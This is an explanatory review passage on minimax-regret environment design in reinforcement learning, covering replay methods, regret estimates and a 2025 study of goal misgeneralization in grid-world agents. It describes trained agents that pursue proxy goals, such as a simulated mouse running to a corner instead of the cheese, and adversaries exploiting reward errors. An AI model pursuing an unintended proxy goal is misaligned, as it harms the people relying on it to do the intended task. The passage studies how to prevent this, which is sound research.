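Later methods mostly avoided training an adversary. Prioritized level replay generates levels at random, scores each by how much the agent could still learn from it, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The agent trains partly on these and partly on new random levels.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed in 2021 that training on the random levels weakens the guarantee. Suppose the store selects for regret and supplies a share p of the training levels, and returns span a range B. At equilibrium, the agent's largest regret may exceed the minimum possible by up to 2B(1 − p). If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the levels come from the store, this bound is 1, which is no guarantee because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Their solution, robust prioritized level replay, uses new levels only for scoring and updates the agent only on stored ones. The agent learns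 from less data, but on human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks it did better than an agent trained with ordinary replay.

Jack Parker-Holder, Dennis and others introduced ACCEL in 2022. It makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, so that easier levels can become hard ones. Mediratta and colleagues credit the editing with a rapid rise in complexity and strong results in new environments.

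In 2023, Mediratta and colleagues studied two ways PAIRED fails. In mazes, the adversary's choices lose their randomness too early, and it keeps building a narrow range of levels. In a car-racing task, the adversary found simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. It kept being rewarded for those tracks, so it built nothing harder, and after five million steps the protagonist still could not drive a simple round track. PAIRED matched or exceeded the replay methods after changes that included rewarding randomness and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

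### When the largest regret cannot fall

Even a perfect regret-maximizing adversary can stop an agent from learning. In the T-shaped corridors described earlier, the agent cannot tell which arm leads to the goal, and its largest regret cannot fall below 1. Beukman and colleagues add ordinary mazes, where regret never exceeds 0.9. The adversary then always picks the corridors, and the agent may never learn to solve a maze. Failing at mazes does not make a policy worse under minimax regret, because only its largest regret counts.

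Another example from Beukman and colleagues has 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling it earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. The agent sees which lever is correct in some levels but not in others, where the rewards are ten times as large. When the answer is hidden, guessing at random earns about −9.7 on average. The best possible return is 10, so the regret is about 19.7, and no policy can lower the maximum regret further. Choosing the wrong lever when the answer is visible produces a regret of only 2, so an agent can ignore the visible answer and still satisfy minimax regret. Robust level replay produced such an agent, even though the researchers gave the algorithm exact regret values.

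They propose solving the game repeatedly. After finding a minimax regret policy, the algorithm removes the levels that the adversary was using and fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them. It then minimizes the largest regret over the remaining levels, repeating the process until none are left. The maximum regret never rises, and the agent keeps improving wherever it can recognize that it is in a different kind of level. An agent trained with their algorithm, ReMiDi, learned to pull the right lever whenever it was visible.

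Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove. They acknowledge that such regret has seldom been a serious problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate regret estimates keep the adversary from settling on levels that contain it. More accurate estimates would make the problem more common. ReMiDi also requires knowledge of which observations can occur in which levels, which may be impractical outside small environments.

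### When training teaches the wrong odds

A teacher that favours hard levels changes how often chance events occur in training. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that seldom meets ice and can hardly see it in advance. If training makes ice common, the car may learn to drive slowly in fair weather. Suppose driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −90 on an icy one, driving slowly earns 6 on both, and one road in a hundred is icy. Driving fast then earns 9 on average, so it is the better choice. An agent trained with ice on half the roads would expect −40 from driving fast, so it would drive slowly.

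Minimax regret itself leads to this caution. Driving fast on ice has a regret of 96, while driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of only 4, so an agent following the rule drives slowly 96% of the time. But a designer who knows how often roads freeze does not need a rule for handling ignorance about ice.

Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, uses this knowledge. The teacher may still choose icy roads with any frequency, but at each step SAMPLR redraws the hidden facts using their true probabilities, given what the agent has observed so far, and computes the reward and next state from the redrawn situation. A car therefore learns mostly from dry roads when it has seen no sign of ice, and from icy roads when it is already skidding. The method needs the true frequencies and a simulator that can restart from any state. In two test domains, it learned robust policies where robust level replay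 failed.

### Do the estimates measure regret?

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages how far the agent's results exceed its predictions. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the agent's best return so far in a level and subtracts the return it now predicts. Both tend to be low for a hard level, because the agent rarely does well there.

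In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked which levels these estimates select. With maximum Monte Carlo, agents already succeeded in an average of 84% of attempts at the levels that prioritized replay had stored, and 97% at those that ACCEL had stored. They also measured each level's "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, but the stored levels averaged 0.01 or 0.02. In a simulated task where four robots find their way around obstacles, the existing methods did not beat domain randomization.

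Their own method tries thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest learnability. To compare methods, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the levels where each agent did worst, and tested the agent on those again. With a single robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the whole sample, but the new method did better on the worst levels. An idealized method, which trained on the solvable levels with the highest failure rate, did about as well as the new one. Because failure rate on solvable levels is close to true regret in this task, the results count against the regret estimates much more than against minimax regret.

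Some later methods replace regret, and others try to estimate it better. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* selects levels by learnability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still calls misestimated regret "a fundamental challenge", because it can lead the teacher to choose levels where the agent does badly only by chance.

Mead and colleagues estimate regret from cases where an agent reaches a position it rates highly and then does worse than it expected, because a better return was probably available. An agent may also overrate its position in an impossible level, so the researchers give a score of zero to any level it has never solved. This also discards solvable levels that are still beyond the agent. In mazes with a locked door and a key, replay did extremely badly with the older estimates and much better with the new one, while selecting levels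 by learnability did poorly. As the mazes grew from 13 to 21 squares across, random generation seldom produced useful levels. A trained level builder then did substantially better than replay, though training took about four times as long.

There has also been progress on convergence. Monette and colleagues give the teacher a fixed list of levels and let it adjust only the probability of each, with a bonus for spreading the probability out. They prove that training then finds a policy that small adjustments can barely improve, provided the teacher learns much faster than the agent and the agent's network is smooth enough. Such a policy may still be far from the best one. Unlike the version in the proof, the one they tested replaces levels during training and uses a different learning algorithm. In mazes where a program could calculate the true regret, training on it gave by far the best results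 in the worst levels. In a more varied set of grid-world tasks, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability.

### Shifts inside and outside the parameter set

Minimax regret is well suited to one kind of distribution shift, a change in how often the designer's levels occur. If an agent's regret is at most r in every level, its average regret is at most r for any mixture of those levels. Training on random levels gives no such protection. An agent with a regret of 1 in ten levels out of a thousand and 0 in the rest has an average regret of only 0.01, but its average rises to 1 if it meets only those ten in use. The bound is useful only if r is small, as the levers show, so training must actually have reached a low maximum regret.

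The theory covers only conditions that some setting of the parameters can produce. Evidence about other conditions comes from experiments. The hopper is the clearest case, because the adversary controlled only torques and the tests changed mass and friction. The hopper's success suggests that practice against one kind of disturbance can help with another, but an agent trained in mazes with fixed walls could still fail when something in the maze moves.

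A designer can respond by making the set of levels larger. In the January 2026 talk on setter-solver games that UCL ELLIS announced, Dennis proposed to apply these methods to tool use, computer use, mathematics and coding. A program that writes mathematics problems can set impossible ones, whereas a Go player cannot, because both players follow the same rules. Dennis therefore presents PAIRED as suitable for such cases and ReMiDi as an improvement where tasks conflict. According to the abstract, ReMiDi keeps improving the agent until it cannot do better on one task without doing worse on another. The guarantee proved in 2024 is weaker, because ReMiDi keeps the behaviour it learned for the first levels even if some other behaviour would do equally well there and better elsewhere. The talk also covered Rational Policy Gradient, which prevents the setter from producing opponents that sabotage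 themselves in games where the players' interests partly coincide.

For physical tasks, Dennis points to training in worlds generated by the Genie models. Mead and colleagues likewise suggest using a regret estimate to guide such a model, so that a designer would not have to specify how each parameter affects what the agent sees. The levels would include whatever the model can generate, along with any errors in how it simulates the physical world.

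## Minimax regret and goal misgeneralization

The maze tests of 2020 measured whether an agent could reach its goal in an unfamiliar layout. An agent can also fail by navigating well to the wrong place. Suppose a designer trains a simulated mouse to find cheese, and the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner of the training mazes. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn nearly the same reward, so the mouse may learn either. If it learns to go to the corner, it will run there even when the cheese is somewhere else.

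This is goal misgeneralization. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that in training rewards nearly the same behaviour as the true goal. A mouse that got lost would also miss the cheese, but that would be a loss of skill. The difference matters because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incapable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

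Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, with Dennis as last author, studied the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (July 2025). They note that in an earlier experiment with a coin game, informative levels prevented the failure when they made up 2% of training. They study what happens when such levels are much rarer.

### Levels that separate two goals

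A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training on that level doesn't reward the mouse more for seeking the cheese than for seeking the corner.

A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. For example, if the proxy goal is "go to the corner" and the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can run to the corner and sit there until time runs out. The definition requires only some policy, not all, because many policies may be optimal for the proxy goal. If walls cut off the corner, every policy is equally good at "go to the corner", including one that happens to collect the cheese.

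Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe a distribution shift in which the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

### What the two rules permit

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the theorems allow an error of up to ε. The first theorem covers ordinary training, which maximizes average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where its true return is more than βC below the best possible.

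The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then for any mixture of levels in the level space, its average true return is within ε of the best possible for that mixture.

Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.9. This C is realistic for the paper's mazes, where reaching the cheese within 100 steps earns more than 0.9 and sitting in the corner earns nothing. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in 99% of the training levels and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the slack. In deployment, every level is distinguishing, so the mouse loses more than 0.9 on average. Minimax regret rules this mouse out because its largest regret is above 0.9 and the limit is 0.02.

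The second theorem holds because the policy can see the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, so the bound on mixtures from the previous section applies. The proof does not use the proxy goal, so the designer does not have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret by up to δ, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

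Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best under every mixture must be within ε of minimax regret, since one possible mixture consists entirely of the policy's worst level.

The comparison is not as even as it looks, because the two theorems apply the same ε to different quantities. Getting the largest regret down to 0.02 is much harder than getting the average loss down to 0.02. With α = 0.01, average-return training would give similar protection if it came within 0.0002 of the best average, because its average loss on distinguishing levels could then be at most 0.0002/0.01, or 0.02. This assumes that deployment draws its distinguishing levels in the same proportions as training. Average-return training can therefore work, but it needs a hundred times the precision, while minimax regret needs an adversary that can find the rare levels.

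### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes on 13 by 13 grids. In the third, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Picking up every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but an agent that has come to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them when they are plentiful.

| Grid world | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that domain randomization needed |
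|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese placed at random | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish in the same square | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which also edits the levels it stores. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%.

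The researchers also checked that the failures were not just a loss of skill. The agents that failed still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and in the two cheese worlds they earned high returns on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels by going to the corner or the dish rather than wandering.

More training helped domain randomization somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if longer training reduces the slack. At lower values of α, it was less robust even after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million. Comparing by step count slightly favors the regret-based methods, which play extra episodes to score levels and took about twice as long to run, but this advantage is small compared with the extra training that domain randomization received.

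### Why a learner picks the proxy

The first theorem shows only that average-return training permits a proxy-seeking policy. Whether training finds one depends on what the learner picks up most easily. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish easy to notice by encoding its position in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese's position in only one. When they used one layer for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low values of α. Adding layers for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold in that world therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the dish.

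Brown and Young (2026) examine these preferences more fully in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and a preference from the first stage often survived the second. Distinguishing levels could still correct an early mistake, because a mouse that prefers the corner would miss the cheese in them, whereas the second stage of this experiment contained only the new goal object, so the agents lost nothing by keeping their old preference.

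### Exact and estimated regret

The regret-based methods differed most in how they measured regret. One estimator, a variant of maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return recorded on the level. The other replaces that recorded return with the true maximum return, which a program computes from the maze. In the two cheese worlds, the program calculates a shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

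With exact regret, ACCEL performed well in all three worlds at every positive α tested, including the lowest, where only one in 100,000 randomly generated levels was distinguishing. When regret was estimated instead, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Chests are rare in that world's distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high return there by luck, and the regret estimate fails to identify the levels that would correct the agent.

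The researchers took one trained agent from each set-up in Cheese in the Corner and tested it with the cheese in 122 positions in a single maze. Agents trained with stronger methods and higher values of α reached the cheese in more positions, but even some of these agents failed to reach it in some.

### When no training level is distinguishing

At α = 0, replay cannot help because the random generator never produces a distinguishing level to store. ACCEL also failed in the main experiments, where the researchers limited its edits to changes like adding walls or moving the mouse's starting point. When they let the edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and avoided goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

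This result fits the second theorem, which depends on the level space, not on how often the random generator produces each level. But if the level space contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary cannot find any, and a mouse that goes to the corner has zero regret in every available maze. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

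### Maximin and hidden information

Maximin does not give the same protection. If the level space includes one maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy's lowest return is 0, so maximin ranks the corner-seeking mouse equal to the best policy. An appendix to the 2025 paper proves more generally that when some levels allow only low returns, a maximin policy need not do better than that low return on any other level.

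In the accompanying experiment on Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes stored by worst-case adversaries were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels, so the experiment mainly shows a loss of skill, while the theorem shows that maximin can permit goal misgeneralization.

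Minimax regret's guarantee weakens when the agent cannot see everything that matters. The loss may then be as high as ε plus the difference between the lowest maximum regret achievable across all levels and the lowest average regret achievable in deployment.

If the level space includes the T-shaped corridors described earlier, the gap for ordinary mazes is 1, so a mouse that always runs to the corner in those mazes could still satisfy minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement, similar to Beukman and colleagues', that keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels.

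### A correct reward is part of the argument

The theorems and experiments assume that the reward is right in the distinguishing levels. Minimax regret over levels makes an agent pursue the written reward more reliably, whether or not the designer intended it. If a designer rewarded the corner by mistake, the adversary would look for mazes where the mouse failed to reach the corner. The reward is most likely to be wrong in the rare situations the method relies on, because a designer who never thought of a situation probably did not check the reward there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that future methods treat the true goal as underspecified in such levels.

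Minimax regret can also handle uncertainty about rewards if the adversary chooses reward functions instead of levels. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a set of reward functions that fit what the user has said so far. They look for the policy whose largest regret over that set is smallest, and then ask the user questions that narrow the set.

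Suppose a mouse must choose between cheese worth somewhere from 0 to 1 and a crumb worth exactly 0.1. As in the earlier choice between the gamble and the safe option, maximin takes the crumb and minimax regret takes the cheese, for which the largest possible regret is 0.1. If the user then confirms that the cheese is worth at least 0.1, that regret falls to zero, so nobody needs to know the cheese's exact value. In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier likewise found good or optimal policies when rewards were specified very imprecisely.

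Their method needs a known model of the environment and a user who answers correctly, and the exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of states and actions grows. But it addresses a problem that choosing levels cannot. If the intended goal could be either the cheese or the corner, each worth 1, and the mouse can reach only one, its best option is to toss a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5. Asking the designer one question would reduce that regret, which adding more mazes cannot do.

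Even with the right reward, an agent with a small regret is not always safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* lists the 2025 paper among works that measure performance against the best possible policy, and argues that this measure cannot distinguish a suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. It proposes comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. Suppose the best possible return is 1. An agent with a regret of 0.02 gets a return of 0.98, which is harmful if deploying nothing would return 0.99, while an agent with a regret of 0.5 is a great improvement if deploying nothing would return 0.1. A designer would have to know the return from deploying nothing to turn the theorem's ε into a safety guarantee.

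### Would more capable systems help?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should work better as AI systems improve. A more capable system would also make a better adversary, able to find or invent rarer situations in which an agent pursues the wrong goal. Their results with ACCEL, their most flexible adversary, support this when it had exact regret values.

Better search helps only if the adversary is searching for real regret. In Keys and Chests, the regret estimates misled ACCEL even more than they misled replay, which the researchers attribute to ACCEL's greater flexibility. Mead and colleagues also got poor results when they trained a level builder to maximize either of two standard regret estimates directly. Errors in the reward could cause a similar problem. A mistake that lets some policy collect a huge return makes a level appear to have high regret, so a stronger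 adversary may steer training towards the designer's mistakes.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to test whether minimax regret reduces goal misgeneralization in language models. The nearest work is *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which one language model writes training environments as Python programs and learns to solve them. The model also writes a hint for each environment. *SPADE* estimates regret as the model's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. This estimate makes up 40% of the model's reward as designer, and the other 60% favours environments that the model solves about half the time.

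With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 58.3 on eight mathematics, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of environments. These benchmarks measure capability, not which goal a model would pursue when two goals call for different actions. The hints are also an imperfect measure, since they sometimes misled the smaller models. They would reveal a proxy goal only if reading the hint changed which goal the model pursued.

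The designer also writes the code that computes the reward. Liu and colleagues check that each program for the game environments is valid and runs, but these checks do not establish that its reward matches its task description. The 2025 theorems assume a correct reward, whereas in this system the model can also get the reward wrong.
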